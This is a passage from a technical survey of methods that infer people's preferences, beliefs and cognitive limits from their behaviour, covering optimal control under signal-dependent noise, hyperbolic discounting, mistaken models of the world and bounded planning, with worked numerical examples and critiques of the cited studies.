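$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = A\hat{x}_t + Bu_t + K_t\,(y_t - H\hat{x}_t) + \eta_t, \qquad u_t = -L_t\,\hat{x}_t$$

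The estimate $\hat{x}$ is the person's belief about the state, and η is the noise in that belief. K determines how far the person revises the belief when they sense something different from what they expected, and L determines how strongly they act on the belief.

If all noise had a fixed size, the observer could work out the best K without knowing the person's costs, and the best L without knowing how noisy the person is. Engineers call this the separation principle. It fails when noise depends on the signal, as Todorov's formula for the best controller shows:

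$$L_t = \left(R + B^{\top}S^x_{t+1}B + \sum_i C_i^{\top}\left(S^x_{t+1}+S^e_{t+1}\right)C_i\right)^{-1} B^{\top}S^x_{t+1}A$$

$S^x$ measures the future cost of being in a bad state, and $S^e$ the extra future cost of being wrong about the state. The formula adds the sum containing the motor noise C to the effort cost R, so noise discourages strong commands just as effort does. For the single reach at the start of this section, the formula reduces to 1/(1 + r/q + k²).

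L now depends on K, because how much harm a noisy command does depends on how well the person can detect and correct its effects. K also depends on L, because stronger commands make the position of the hand less certain, and because the person's actions determine which states they pass through and so how well they can sense those states. Todorov solves for the two in turns. He holds K fixed and works backward from the end of the movement to find the best L, then holds L fixed and works forward to find the best K, and repeats. No step can raise the expected cost, so the procedure always converges. To make the problem solvable, Todorov requires K to be chosen before the movement starts. In tests, this restriction made almost no difference for the tasks of interest.

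### Inferring costs from noisy movements

Todorov's procedure predicts behavior from costs. *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics* (Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf, 2021) introduced a method for inferring costs from behavior. It uses only recorded movements, whereas most earlier methods also required other information, such as the commands or the controller.

The main difficulty is that the observer and the person know different things. The observer sees where the hand is, but the person acts on where they believe it is. Because that belief depends on everything the person has sensed so far, the next movement depends on the whole history. The observer deals with this by keeping track of a belief about the person's belief:

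1. Pick trial values for the costs, and solve for L and K with Todorov's procedure.
2. Start with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over what the person believes at the start of the movement.
3. Predict the next state and the person's next belief together. The exact prediction is not Gaussian, because the noise multiplies a command that is itself uncertain, so replace it with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance.
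4. Calculate how probable the recorded next state was under this prediction. Then use the recorded state to update the distribution over the person's belief, and move on to the next time step.
5. Multiply these probabilities over all time steps and all movements to get the likelihood of the trial costs. Try other costs until the likelihood is as high as possible.

An observer can infer a person's belief from a movement. Suppose the observer estimates that a person believes the target is 10 cm away, that this estimate has a standard deviation of 2 cm, and that the observer knows the person always tries to cover half of the distance they believe remains. For simplicity, assume the motor noise has a fixed standard deviation of 1 cm. The observer expects a movement of 5 cm, with a variance of 0.25 × 4 + 1 = 2. The person moves 6 cm, which is 1 cm more than expected. The covariance between belief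 and movement is 0.5 × 4 = 2, so the observer raises the estimate of the believed distance by (2/2) × 1 cm, to 11 cm. The standard deviation of the estimate falls from 2 to about 1.4 cm.

Schultheis and colleagues tested the method on simulated arm movements in which they knew the true costs. They inferred weights on effort, on the hand's final velocity and on the final force from 100 simulated reaches at a time. The average error was 0.027 on a logarithmic scale, so the estimates were off by a few percent. When the observer's model left out signal-dependent noise, the error was 1.766, so the estimates were typically wrong by a factor of more than five. Adding fixed noise with the correct average size reduced the error only to 0.702, a factor of two or more. Even this comparison favored the fixed-noise model, because with real data an observer would not know the average noise without already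 knowing the costs.

These figures show how much a wrong noise model can distort the results, but they come from simulated people who fit the full model perfectly. The noise was also known in advance, and only the costs had to be inferred. In the one-command example, an observer who assumes k = 0.4 when it is really 0.5 would attribute 0.16 of the 0.25 to noise and wrongly attribute the remaining 0.09 to a dislike of effort. Schultheis and colleagues point out that their likelihood could in principle also be used to infer the noise.

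The accuracy of the inferred costs also depends on the quality of the recording. When the observer could see only the position of the hand, the error rose to 0.04 for effort, 0.11 for final velocity and 0.26 for final force. The fitted costs still reproduced the positions well because, as in the bar experiment, rather different weights led to nearly the same movement.

The only real movements in the study came from a rhesus monkey, which had to reach for a target and hold its hand there to get a reward. Simulations with the fitted costs looked convincingly like the monkey's reaches. Nobody knows the monkey's true costs, so this is evidence that the model can describe real movements, but not that it can recover what the monkey wanted.

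### People following a moving target

A study of human tracking provides a better test, because an independent experiment had measured one of the inferred quantities. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* (Straub and Rothkopf, 2022) reanalyzed recordings of three people who used a mouse to follow a blurry blob that wandered randomly across a screen. The blob had six versions, some harder to see than others. The same people had also taken a conventional test, making many separate judgments about the positions of the same blobs. Both tasks give an estimate of perceptual uncertainty, meaning how precisely a person can see where the blob is.

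The tracking task had consistently given much higher estimates than the conventional test. The original analysis assumed that the cursor was always where the person believed the blob to be, so any clumsiness or reluctance to move the mouse counted as poor eyesight. Straub and Rothkopf compared this model with three richer ones, each of which includes everything in the one before:

| Model | What it adds |
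|---|---|
| Kalman filter | Uncertainty about where the blob is |
| Optimal actor | Uncertainty about where the cursor is, and variability in the person's actions |
| Bounded actor | A cost of moving the mouse |
| Subjective actor | Possibly false beliefs about how the blob moves |

All four models use noise of a fixed size, so the separation principle holds and the calculations are easier. In simulations that penalized movement, the two models without this penalty overestimated perceptual uncertainty. The Kalman filter, which also leaves out action variability, did worst.

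The real data showed the same pattern. For the five more visible blobs, the Kalman filter gave an average perceptual uncertainty 3.46 times that of the conventional test, and the subjective actor gave one 2.39 times as large. The subjective actor removed a little under half of the excess. For the faintest blob, the ratios were 5.87 and 4.40. Straub and Rothkopf suggest that people may have given up following the faintest blob even when they could still see it, or that the eye needs more time to gather information when contrast is low. They also note that conventional tests often disagree with one another, so not all of the remaining gap is model error.

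A model with more parameters nearly always fits better, so Straub and Rothkopf used a score that estimates how well each model would predict new data. The subjective actor had clearly the best score for all three people. It also reproduced the timing of their responses better, with a correlation of 0.86 between the simulated and recorded patterns, compared with 0.61 for the Kalman filter. In another experiment, where three people followed a target with a finger, the subjective actor did best for two of them and the bounded actor for the third.

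This is good evidence that a richer model of a person's limits can improve an inference, at least for perceptual uncertainty. The evidence is weaker for the other quantities. The three mouse users differed in how variable their actions were and how much they seemed to dislike moving, and two seemed to expect the blob to keep drifting in the same direction, which it didn't. But no separate experiment measured their dislike of moving or their beliefs about the blob. The model did beat three simpler models, but other explanations for the same behavior might do better.

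### Moving in order to see

When people cannot see well, they take some actions to get information. Someone may carry a jar to the window because the label is hard to read, and an observer who assumes perfect eyesight might conclude that they like standing at the window.

In *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023) built a method that can distinguish the two. It extends the work of Schultheis and colleagues to nonlinear problems, such as an arm with two joints, by approximating the problem as linear near each recorded movement. It also infers the motor and sensory noise, so the observer doesn't have to know them beforehand.

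They tested it on a simulated agent that had to reach a target in a room with a light on one side. The agent's sense of its own position got worse with distance from the light:

$$y_t = x_t + \sigma\,\lvert x_{t,1} - 5\rvert\, w_t$$

Here $x_{t,1}$ is the agent's horizontal position, the light is at 5, w is random noise, and σ sets how fast the uncertainty grows. The agent first went toward the light, away from the target, to find out where it was, and then turned back to the target. The observer's cost function included a penalty for being far from the light, $c\,(x_{t,1}-5)^2$. The true value of c was zero, so the agent had no preference for being near the light.

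From 100 recorded paths, the method recovered the target, a value of c close to zero, and roughly the right σ. Straub and colleagues ran the same test with a version of maximum causal entropy that has no model of the agent's senses. This version also recovered the target, but attributed the detour to a desire to be on that side of the room. An assistant relying on this inference would keep leading people toward the light even after telling them exactly where they were.

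They also compared the two methods on four other tasks, with 100 different settings for each task and 50 simulated movements for each setting. The table gives the median error as a fraction of the true value:

| Task | With a model of the senses | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Walking to a target | 0.31 | 1.99 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 0.12 | 2.21 |
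| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.41 | 3.82 |

The gap is large, but again the simulated agents matched the richer model by design. The method also represents a belief as a single Gaussian, so it is likely to be inaccurate for someone who thinks their keys are either in the kitchen or in the car. The observer must specify in advance how the body moves and what form the noise takes. As the number of unknown quantities grows, more combinations of them can explain the same behavior.

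### Faster inference for single actions

The methods described so far rely on quadratic penalties or approximations to them, because these make the best action easy to calculate. Körding and Wolpert's experiment showed that people don't always penalize errors this way. With other penalties, the observer may have to search for the best action numerically, repeating the search for every set of wants and limits it considers.

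Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*, avoid most of this work by training a neural network to find the best action. They give it many combinations of perceptual uncertainty, action variability, prior belief and cost, and adjust it to minimize the expected cost of its actions. Training takes about 10 minutes and requires no examples solved beforehand. The observer can then draw 20,000 samples from the posterior for a typical set of 60 actions in about 10 seconds. The method applies to tasks with one action at a time, such as throwing a bean bag, not to movements the person corrects along the way. Both sensory and motor noise grow with the size of the signal.

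Faster calculation made it practical to check what researchers can infer from such data. A person whose throws land short may dislike overshooting, or may expect targets to be nearer than they are. In simulations, Straub and colleagues could not reliably tell these two explanations apart. Their estimates of either the cost or the prior belief improved when they fixed the other at its true value. With squared costs, even an exact calculation could not separate a person's sensory noise from how firmly they held their prior belief.

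Changing how well the person can see the target may help distinguish an effort cost from a prior belief. Suppose the target is at 10 and the person reaches to 8. One explanation is an effort cost with r/q = 0.25. Another is that the person expects targets at 5 and gives this expectation a weight of 0.4, so their best guess is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8. If the observer blurs the target, the person should rely more on the expectation. If its weight rises to 0.6, the guess falls to 7, while the effort explanation still predicts 8. Straub and colleagues simulated a similar experiment. With 45 actions at each of two levels of blur, they could estimate both the effort cost and the prior belief well. With 90 actions at a single level, the estimates were less certain and their errors tended to occur together.

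They also analyzed data from people throwing bean bags, sliding a virtual puck and producing a set amount of force, trying seven cost functions on each. One bean-bag thrower overshot near targets and undershot far ones. The model explained this by a prior belief close to the true average distance, and slightly favored a cost function that treats overshooting and undershooting differently. For a person sliding the puck, the data could not distinguish between the cost functions. For a person producing force, the best fit came from a cost based on the plain size of the error plus a penalty for effort, but the inferred prior belief varied greatly between cost functions, which testing only one would not have revealed.

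## Modeling false beliefs, inconsistent time preferences and people who are still learning

If a bean-bag thrower expects targets to be at the average distance, an observer needs to know this to make sense of the throws. Observers also need to know what people believe about things like queues, opening hours and what a button does. People with accurate beliefs may still abandon their own plans, and some people are still learning what they like while being observed.

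### Acting well on a wrong map

To allow for false beliefs, the observer can assume that the person chooses well by a wrong picture of the world, and infer the picture and the goal together. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a general formula for a goal g and a series of beliefs b, given the person's actions a:

$$P(g, b \mid a) \;\propto\; P(g) \sum_{s} P(s_0, b_0) \prod_{t \ge 1} \pi(a_t \mid g, b_{t-1}) \; P(s_t \mid a_t, s_{t-1}) \; P(b_t \mid s_t)$$

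Here s is the actual state of the world, and the sum runs over every course the world could have taken. The person's policy π depends on their belief b, but what happens next depends on s. The last factor describes how the person's belief responds to the new state. An observer who assumes that people are always right sets b equal to s. Economists call a version of this rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust describe it as a strong assumption.

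The commuter from the first section goes to café A 80% of the time, either because they prefer it or because they wrongly imagine a long queue at B, where they would be 1 unit better off. Both explanations predict the same choices, so an observer who starts with even odds will still have even odds after a thousand mornings. This uncertainty is already better than being sure of the wrong answer. If the commuter then reads and believes a sign saying that B has no queue, the explanations predict different choices. With β = 1, a commuter who prefers A will still go to B only 20% of the time, while one who was mistaken will go there 73% of the time. A single visit to B moves the odds to about 3.7 to 1 in favor of the mistaken belief.

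The observer can only find mistakes that the model allows for. If the commuter avoids B because of a rumor about the kitchen, an observer whose model includes only beliefs about queues will misread the effect of the sign.

### Setting out for the meal and taking the treat

People also make plans that they later drop, even when nothing has surprised them. Psychologists often model this with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward of size V at a delay of D steps has a present value of

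$$\frac{V}{1+D}$$

Under this formula, unlike with a fixed discount factor, a person's preference can reverse as time passes. Suppose a person leaving work can take either of two roads. One leads in three steps to a kiosk that sells a treat worth 6. The other passes an identical kiosk after three steps and reaches a restaurant two steps later, where a meal is worth 10.

| Steps to the kiosk | Present value of the treat | Present value of the meal |
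|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 6 | 3.33 |

The person sets out for the meal because, at the start, the meal is worth 1.67 to them and the treat 1.5. At the kiosk, the treat is worth 6 and the meal 3.33, so they take the treat.

An observer who assumes noisy rationality with β = 1 and ignores delay would misread this behavior. If the treat were better than the meal by 4, the two roads would be equally good, since both reach a kiosk in three steps. The person would take the restaurant road half the time and then buy the treat with probability 0.98, which gives a likelihood of 0.49. If the meal were better by 4, as it actually is, the person would almost certainly take the restaurant road but would then stop at the kiosk with probability only 0.018. The observer therefore considers the wrong answer more than 25 times as likely as the right one, and after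 a week of such evenings would be almost certain of it. Adding a fixed discount factor γ would not help, because it would shrink the meal's value by γ² relative to the treat's at every distance, so the person's preference could never reverse.

An observer who models the reversal gets a likelihood of 0.51 for the true values (0.54 for the choice of road times 0.94 for the stop). If the treat were worth 10 and the meal 6, the likelihood would be 0.50. One evening therefore leaves this observer reasonably undecided, because someone who simply loves treats could have taken the same walk. The observer learns more from an evening when the person knows the kiosk on the restaurant road is closed. A person with the true values then takes that road 54% of the time and a treat lover 18%, so each dinner at the restaurant triples the odds in favor of the true values.

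The person in this example is naive: they don't foresee their own change of mind. A sophisticated person foresees it and plans around it. Suppose the meal is worth 12, and a third road reaches the restaurant in six steps without passing a kiosk. The sophisticated person knows that they would stop at a kiosk, because once there they would value the treat at 6 and the meal at 4. At the outset, the treat is worth 1.5 to them and the meal by the longer road is worth 12/7, or about 1.71, so they take the longer road. To an observer who assumes noisy rationality, this looks like a pointless detour or a fondness for walking.

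### Reading a walk past the donut shop

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) combined false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting in one model. Its simulated diner walks around a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. The diner is noisily rational, but a reward d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its size, where k sets how strongly the diner discounts. Naive diners plan as if their future selves will keep measuring delays from the time of planning, while sophisticated diners know that they will measure delays afresh at each choice.

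An observer using the model infers five things together: how much the diner enjoys each restaurant, which ones the diner believes are open, whether the diner is naive, is sophisticated or does not discount at all, the value of k, and how noisy the choices are. Evans and colleagues gave each quantity a uniform prior over a limited range, divided the ranges into a grid, and calculated the posterior by going through the combinations. Each restaurant has an immediate and a delayed reward, so a donut can be enjoyable now and disappointing later.

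In one walk, the diner takes the shortest path toward the vegetarian café but goes into the second donut shop just before arriving. This is an odd route for someone who wanted a donut, because the first donut shop was closer. In the model, either very noisy choices or naive planning can explain it. If the diner is naive, they must value the café more than the donuts, since they set out for it, but not so much more that the donuts couldn't tempt them.

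In another walk, the diner takes a longer route to the café that avoids the second donut shop. A sophisticated diner would do this to avoid temptation. But the longer route passes the noodle shop, and if that shop is closed, the diner may have wanted noodles and not known it was closed. The model keeps both explanations, but it gives noodles a high value only when it also gives the diner a strong belief that the shop was open.

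In the case closest to the kiosk example, the diner eats donuts in two episodes and goes to the café in one. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the diner prefers the café. Without hyperbolic discounting, the model found it more likely that the diner prefers donuts, and could explain the café visit only as noise.

The diner is imaginary and has no real preferences to check the model against, so Evans and colleagues compared the model's answers with people's. In the first experiment, 120 people rated explanations of the two walks after seeing earlier episodes in which the diner had chosen the café. They rated giving in to temptation highest for the first walk and avoiding temptation highest for the second. In the next experiment, 71 people wrote their own explanations without seeing those episodes. Temptation then ranked below false beliefs and plain preferences, both in people's answers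 and in the model's. Temptation explains the walks only if the values of the restaurants fall in a narrow range, so the model gives it less weight unless there is other evidence for it.

In the last experiment, 50 people saw the three episodes and 54% of them said that the diner preferred the café. Evans and colleagues compare this with the model's 59%, but the agreement is weak evidence. The paper gives the 54% a 95% margin of 7 points, which is about one standard error. The correct margin for 50 people is about 14 points, so the result is consistent with an even split. The 54% is also a share of people, while the model's 59% is a degree of confidence. Better evidence is that so many people chose the café even though the diner ate donuts in two of the three episodes.

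Even perfect agreement with human judgments would show only that the model makes inferences about other people the way people do. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgment is a priority for further work.

They also treat the undiscounted reward as what the diner really prefers, which the formula V/(1 + D) does not justify. Somebody has to decide that the diner's preference three steps from the kiosk counts for more than the preference at the kiosk. The paper's example is a smoker who wishes to quit and regrets every cigarette, and that regret is a good reason to decide this way. There is no such reason when a person takes the treat and is glad of it, even though that person may walk the same route as someone who regrets it.

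### Learning how a person thinks things work

People can be wrong about what their actions do, as well as about facts such as which shops are open. If you press a button that you think moves you left, but it moves you down, an observer who knows the real controls will conclude that you wanted to go down.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, built a method for learning such mistakes. They assumed that a person's choices are noisily rational according to the person's own picture of the dynamics, meaning how each action changes the world. Under maximum causal entropy, the value of an action is then

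$$Q(s,a) = E_{s' \sim \hat{T}(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

where $\hat{T}$ is the person's picture and V(s') is the value of the next state. The method has two stages. In the first, the observer watches the person attempt tasks with known goals and looks for the $\hat{T}$ that makes the recorded actions most likely. In the second, the observer keeps $\hat{T}$ fixed and uses it to infer goals in new tasks.

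One known task is not enough to infer a person's beliefs about what their actions do. If the person is always trying to reach the same corner, the observer could explain any action by supposing that the person thinks every button leads straight there. Using several tasks rules this out, because the same beliefs have to explain attempts to reach different places. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting $\hat{T}$ to outcomes that some real action could produce, so that the person could only be wrong by confusing one action with another. This helped when the confusion was the same everywhere, but had mixed effects when it varied from place to place.

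Their first test used a 7-by-7 grid in which any of the 49 squares could be the target. The simulated person mixed up the four direction buttons. With 1,000 demonstrations for each training task, the method accurately learned what the person believed each button did, and its accuracy improved with more tasks. It did much worse when the person mixed up the buttons differently in different squares. In a second test, the simulated person steered a moving point as if inertia did not exist, and kept swinging past the target or out of bounds. The method correctly inferred that the person believed the point would stop as soon as they stopped pushing it.

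Reddy and colleagues then used maximum causal entropy to infer rewards on the grid. It failed when they assumed that the person understood the controls, and succeeded when they used the beliefs learned in the first stage. Learning the beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method, probably because an error in the inferred reward can offset an error in the inferred beliefs. In the button example, "wants to go down" and "wants to go left but has the buttons mixed up" predict the same press.

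In the test with real people, twelve players tried to land a spacecraft between two flags in the video game Lunar Lander. The method inferred from their unassisted attempts that they played as if the game ran more slowly than it did. When a player then pressed a button, an assistant worked out where the player expected the craft to go and chose the action that would bring it closest to that point. Players landed successfully much more often with this help and crashed much less. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7.

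The assistance clearly worked, but it is less clear that the players had false beliefs. It made the craft move 30% more slowly on average, which would probably help anyone whose reactions were too slow for the game, even if they understood the physics. Reddy and colleagues mention a related possibility, that people know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because they cannot plan with the real one. Slow reactions, simplified planning and a false belief could all produce the same landings. The study also didn't infer any player's reward function, so only the simulated grid provided evidence that modeling beliefs helps infer what people want.

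Other researchers have used known goals in the same way. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study that inferred professional tennis players' beliefs about how serve direction affects their chance of winning a game. The researchers could reasonably assume a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing. In *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, subjects steered a cursor to visible targets using their brain signals. The model assumed that they aimed straight at the target from where they thought the cursor was, using an understanding of the controls that could be wrong. A simpler version, in which they aimed from the last position they had seen, did not fit the data.

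### Navigating by a wrong map in the dark

Inverse rational control tries to infer a person's beliefs and rewards together, while allowing for noisy senses. In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Kwon, Daptardar and colleagues describe the behavior they want to explain as "rational but not optimal". They distinguish the task's true parameters, φ, which the observer knows, from the person's internal parameters, θ, which the observer has to infer. The internal parameters cover the rewards, how the person thinks they move, and how noisy their senses are.

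The test task is called catching fireflies. A firefly blinks briefly somewhere on a virtual plain, and the person steers to where they think it was. The ground has no landmarks, so the person has to use the way it seems to flow past to judge how far they have gone. They get a reward if they stop close enough.

Suppose the firefly is 10 meters away and the person stops at 8. They may think they move 25% faster than they do, or they may think that stopping within 2 meters is close enough. A firefly at 20 meters would separate these explanations, because the person would stop at 16 meters in one case and 18 in the other. With noisy senses and many more parameters, the observer needs a general method:

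1. Train one neural network to act well for every θ in a chosen range, by giving it θ as an input along with the current belief about position. The observer then doesn't have to solve the task again for each new guess.
2. Guess a θ, and simulate what the person might have sensed along each recorded path. Kwon and colleagues used 50 simulations for each update.
3. Calculate the belief that each series of sensations would have produced, and how probable the recorded actions are given that belief.
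4. Adjust θ to make the sensations and actions more probable, and repeat.

Kwon and colleagues used 500 simulated trials, each about 5 to 15 steps long, and recovered internal parameters close to the true ones. People and animals do hundreds of trials in such experiments, so the amount of data is realistic. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) used an earlier version of the method on simulated foraging animals, with similar success.

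Reddy and colleagues got poor results from learning both at once, but the beliefs on their grid could be almost anything, whereas the simulated firefly catchers could be wrong only about a limited set of physical quantities. Restricting the possible mistakes makes the inference much easier, but it is safe only if the mistakes people really make are among those the model allows, as the simulated catchers' mistakes always were.

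### People who improve while the observer watches

All the methods so far assume that the person's beliefs about the task, or at least the rules for updating those beliefs, are fixed. Someone new to a film service doesn't yet know which genres they enjoy, so their first choices are experiments. An observer who assumes those choices reflect the person's taste will misjudge it.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, asked what an observer can infer in this situation from a person's choices without seeing how much the person enjoyed each one. They studied two kinds of learner. A no-regret learner eventually does about as well per choice as someone who had known the best option all along. This means that its regret, the total reward it loses compared with always choosing that option, grows more slowly than the number of choices. A noisily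 rational learner chooses by the usual formula with a fixed β, using reward estimates that approach the true rewards over time.

The table gives their results. "Guaranteed" means that the observer's average error goes to zero as the number of choices grows.

| What the observer tries to infer | No-regret learner | Noisily rational learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best option | Guaranteed | Listed as open |
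| The noisily rational choice probabilities that the rewards imply | Impossible | Listed as open |
| The value of every option | Impossible | Guaranteed |

If the person is a no-regret learner, the observer can find the best option by always guessing that it is the person's latest choice. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this strategy loses at most 1 more than the person does.

To prove that nothing more is possible, it is enough to consider a person who orders the same dish every day. They may like only that dish, or they may like every dish equally, and they have no regret in either case. Whatever the observer guesses about their preferences, it will be wrong by a fixed amount every day in at least one of the two cases. An assistant could safely order the dish again, but would not know what to order if the kitchen ran out of it.

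A noisily rational learner keeps occasionally choosing worse options, and the frequency of these choices shows how much worse the options are. The observer can estimate the difference in value by pooling all the choices and applying the noisy rationality formula. Suppose β is 1, and the person picks A and B equally often for the first 100 choices, then learns to pick A 80% of the time. The true difference in value is ln 4, or 1.39. After 1,000 choices, the person has picked A 77% of the time, which gives an estimate of 1.21, and after 10,000 choices the estimate is 1.37. The early choices still affect the estimate, but their effect shrinks as later choices outnumber them.

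The entries listed as open are partly settled, at least for a person who faces the same options each time. If the observer knows every value to within 0.1, the option with the highest estimate is worth at most 0.2 less than the best one. A guarantee for the values therefore carries over to the best option, and also to the choice probabilities, which change only a little when the values do. That leaves unproved only the faster rates that Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture, which would not get worse when the person rarely chooses some option.

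The guarantee for values requires the observer to know β and to be right about the kind of learner. If a no-regret learner ends up choosing A 99.9% of the time, pooling the choices and assuming β = 1 gives an estimated value difference of 6.9, even if A is only slightly better. The learner's estimates also have to approach the truth. A commuter who avoids café B because they imagine a queue there never finds out that there isn't one, so their estimate stays wrong.

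### Inferring what a learner currently believes

*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, October 2026) instead proposes inferring how much better the learner currently thinks one option is than another, whether or not the learner is right. A bandit, named after slot machines, is a repeated choice among options with unknown average rewards.

Their learners choose an option more often if they think it is good or if they are still unsure about it. The probability of choosing option a is

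$$q_a = v\left(\frac{\mu_a - \kappa}{\sigma_a}\right)$$

where μ is the learner's estimate of the average reward, σ is their uncertainty about it, v is a known S-shaped function, and κ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. This closely approximates Thompson sampling, a standard strategy in which the learner picks each option as often as they think it is the best. The observer can turn the formula around:

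$$\mu_A - \mu_B = \sigma_A\, v^{-1}(q_A) - \sigma_B\, v^{-1}(q_B)$$

The unknown κ cancels. The observer doesn't see σ but can calculate it from how often the learner has tried each option, given the learner's initial uncertainty and how much rewards vary.

Suppose v is the cumulative normal distribution, and both the initial uncertainty and the variation in rewards have a variance of 1. After 24 tries of A and 3 of B, σ is 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B. If the learner now picks A 84% of the time, the two values of v⁻¹ are about 1 and −1, so the learner thinks A is better by 0.7. If the learner still picks A 84% of the time after 99 tries of A and 15 of B, it thinks A is better by only 0.35. The difference is smaller because the learner now has less reason to keep experimenting. An observer using noisy rationality with a fixed β would infer the same difference both times.

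The method works only while the learner is still exploring. With the first pair of uncertainties, mistaking a probability of 0.509 for 0.500 changes the inferred difference by about 0.02, while mistaking 0.999 for 0.990 changes it by more than 0.5. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only rounds in which the learner didn't pick their usual favorite and both options had a reasonable chance of being picked. They prove that the average error then shrinks over time, but this average includes all rounds and counts the unused ones as zero. In their simulations, the error on the rounds they used leveled off while the overall average kept falling, mainly because the learner had stopped exploring.

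Learning the true rewards from such a person is slow for a similar reason. Guo and colleagues showed in 2022 that the error in an option's estimated reward can't shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of times the person tries that option. Efficient learners try a bad option only about log T times in T rounds, so going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles the number of tries and lowers the minimum error by about 29%.

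The observer also needs to know the learner's choice probabilities, and a single choice doesn't reveal them. Petriconi and colleagues solved this in one set of simulations by having the learner make 500 to 2,000 choices between belief updates. With four options and 20,000 choices in all, their formula guarantees, with 95% confidence, that every estimated probability is within about 9 percentage points of its true value for batches of 500 and 4 points for batches of 2,000. This is realistic for software that updates in batches, but a person trying out film genres will change their beliefs after far fewer than 500 films.

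## Modeling limited planning, attention and memory

A person with accurate beliefs and stable preferences may still fail to work out what to do. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon argued that nobody has the information or computing power that theories of perfect choice assume, and that people settle for a good enough option. Researchers call this view bounded rationality.

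Simon's view explains why people make mistakes but not which mistakes they will make. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, go further and treat human thinking as the best possible use of limited computational resources. On this view, called resource rationality, a person picks the way of thinking c, such as how far to look ahead, that maximizes

$$E[\text{reward} \mid c] - \text{cost}(c)$$

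Suppose the mental effort of looking for a shortcut bothers you as much as an extra minute of walking. Then looking is worthwhile if you expect it to save you 10 minutes, but not if you expect it to save you 30 seconds. Deciding how much to think also takes thought, so even someone who makes this decision as well as possible will sometimes think too little or too long.

Adding random noise to good decisions produces different mistakes from limited planning. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, point out that under noisy rationality, the probability of an action depends on how good it is, regardless of how hard that is to work out. For example, suppose two junctions each have a turning that saves 3 minutes, but one turning is obvious and the other looks like a dead end. Noisy rationality predicts that people miss both equally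 often. A model in which thinking takes effort predicts that they take the obvious turning and miss the other, and may keep missing it every day.

### The bakery in the courtyard

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food place. The bakery is in a courtyard that can only be reached through an unlocked building. Alice thinks every building is an obstacle, so she walks around the block to the fast-food place.

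Suppose we watch her in three neighborhoods. In the first, the bakery is on the street and she goes there. In the other two it is in a courtyard, and she makes the detour to the fast-food place. Assume that β is 1, that she values one place 2 units more than the other, and that distance doesn't matter to her. The table gives the likelihood of her three choices:

| | Prefers the bakery | Prefers fast food |
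|---|---|---|
| Notices the unlocked buildings | 0.013 | 0.092 |
| Overlooks them | 0.88 | 0.12 |

A plain observer assumes that Alice notices everything, so it uses only the first row and finds that she is about seven times as likely to prefer fast food as the bakery. An observer who starts with even odds that she overlooks the buildings adds up each column and finds that she is four times as likely to prefer the bakery, with a 90% probability that she overlooked the buildings. This second conclusion depends on the first neighborhood. If the bakery had been in a courtyard all three times and Alice had always gone to the fast-food place, even the second observer would find a preference for fast food slightly more likely.

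Rane and colleagues ran a similar test with simulated walkers in three small mazes. They compared a method that inferred only the walker's preference with one that also inferred whether the walker had noticed some openings. For the walker who overlooked the openings and preferred the enclosed goal, the first method assigned high probability to the wrong preference, while the second inferred the correct one. The two methods did about equally well on walkers who had noticed the openings.

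They then showed the same walks to 100 people. For the difficult walker, 70% named the right goal, compared with at least 98% for the other three. The instructions had mentioned that walkers might not be paying attention to the openings, so the result shows only that people can reason this way when prompted. The method also allowed for only two possibilities, that a walker noticed all the openings or none, while someone on a real street could overlook many more things.

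### Searching a little, acting and planning again

People also make mistakes when they can see the whole map, because they set off before planning the whole route. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a player who wants one of three gems in a maze with locked doors, where each key opens one door. The player considers a limited number of positions, favoring those that seem close to the gem, then heads for a promising one and plans again on arrival. The number of positions is random and averages about 38 with the settings used in the main tests.

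A player who plans only a few steps ahead can put their own goal out of reach. Suppose the gem is behind two doors, and the player uses their only key on the first without thinking about the second. An observer who assumes noisy rationality would take this as strong evidence that the player didn't want that gem, since the move made it unreachable. An observer who allows for short plans would conclude that the player did want it, because someone who wanted the gem but hadn't planned far enough ahead would make the same move.

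The observer keeps a set of hypotheses, each pairing a gem with a partial plan for getting it. It reweights the hypotheses after every move and extends a plan only when the player reaches the end of it, which saves a lot of computation. In the gem maze, the method took 0.86 seconds per move on average, compared with 154 seconds for a standard noisy-rationality method, which has to solve the maze for every gem in advance.

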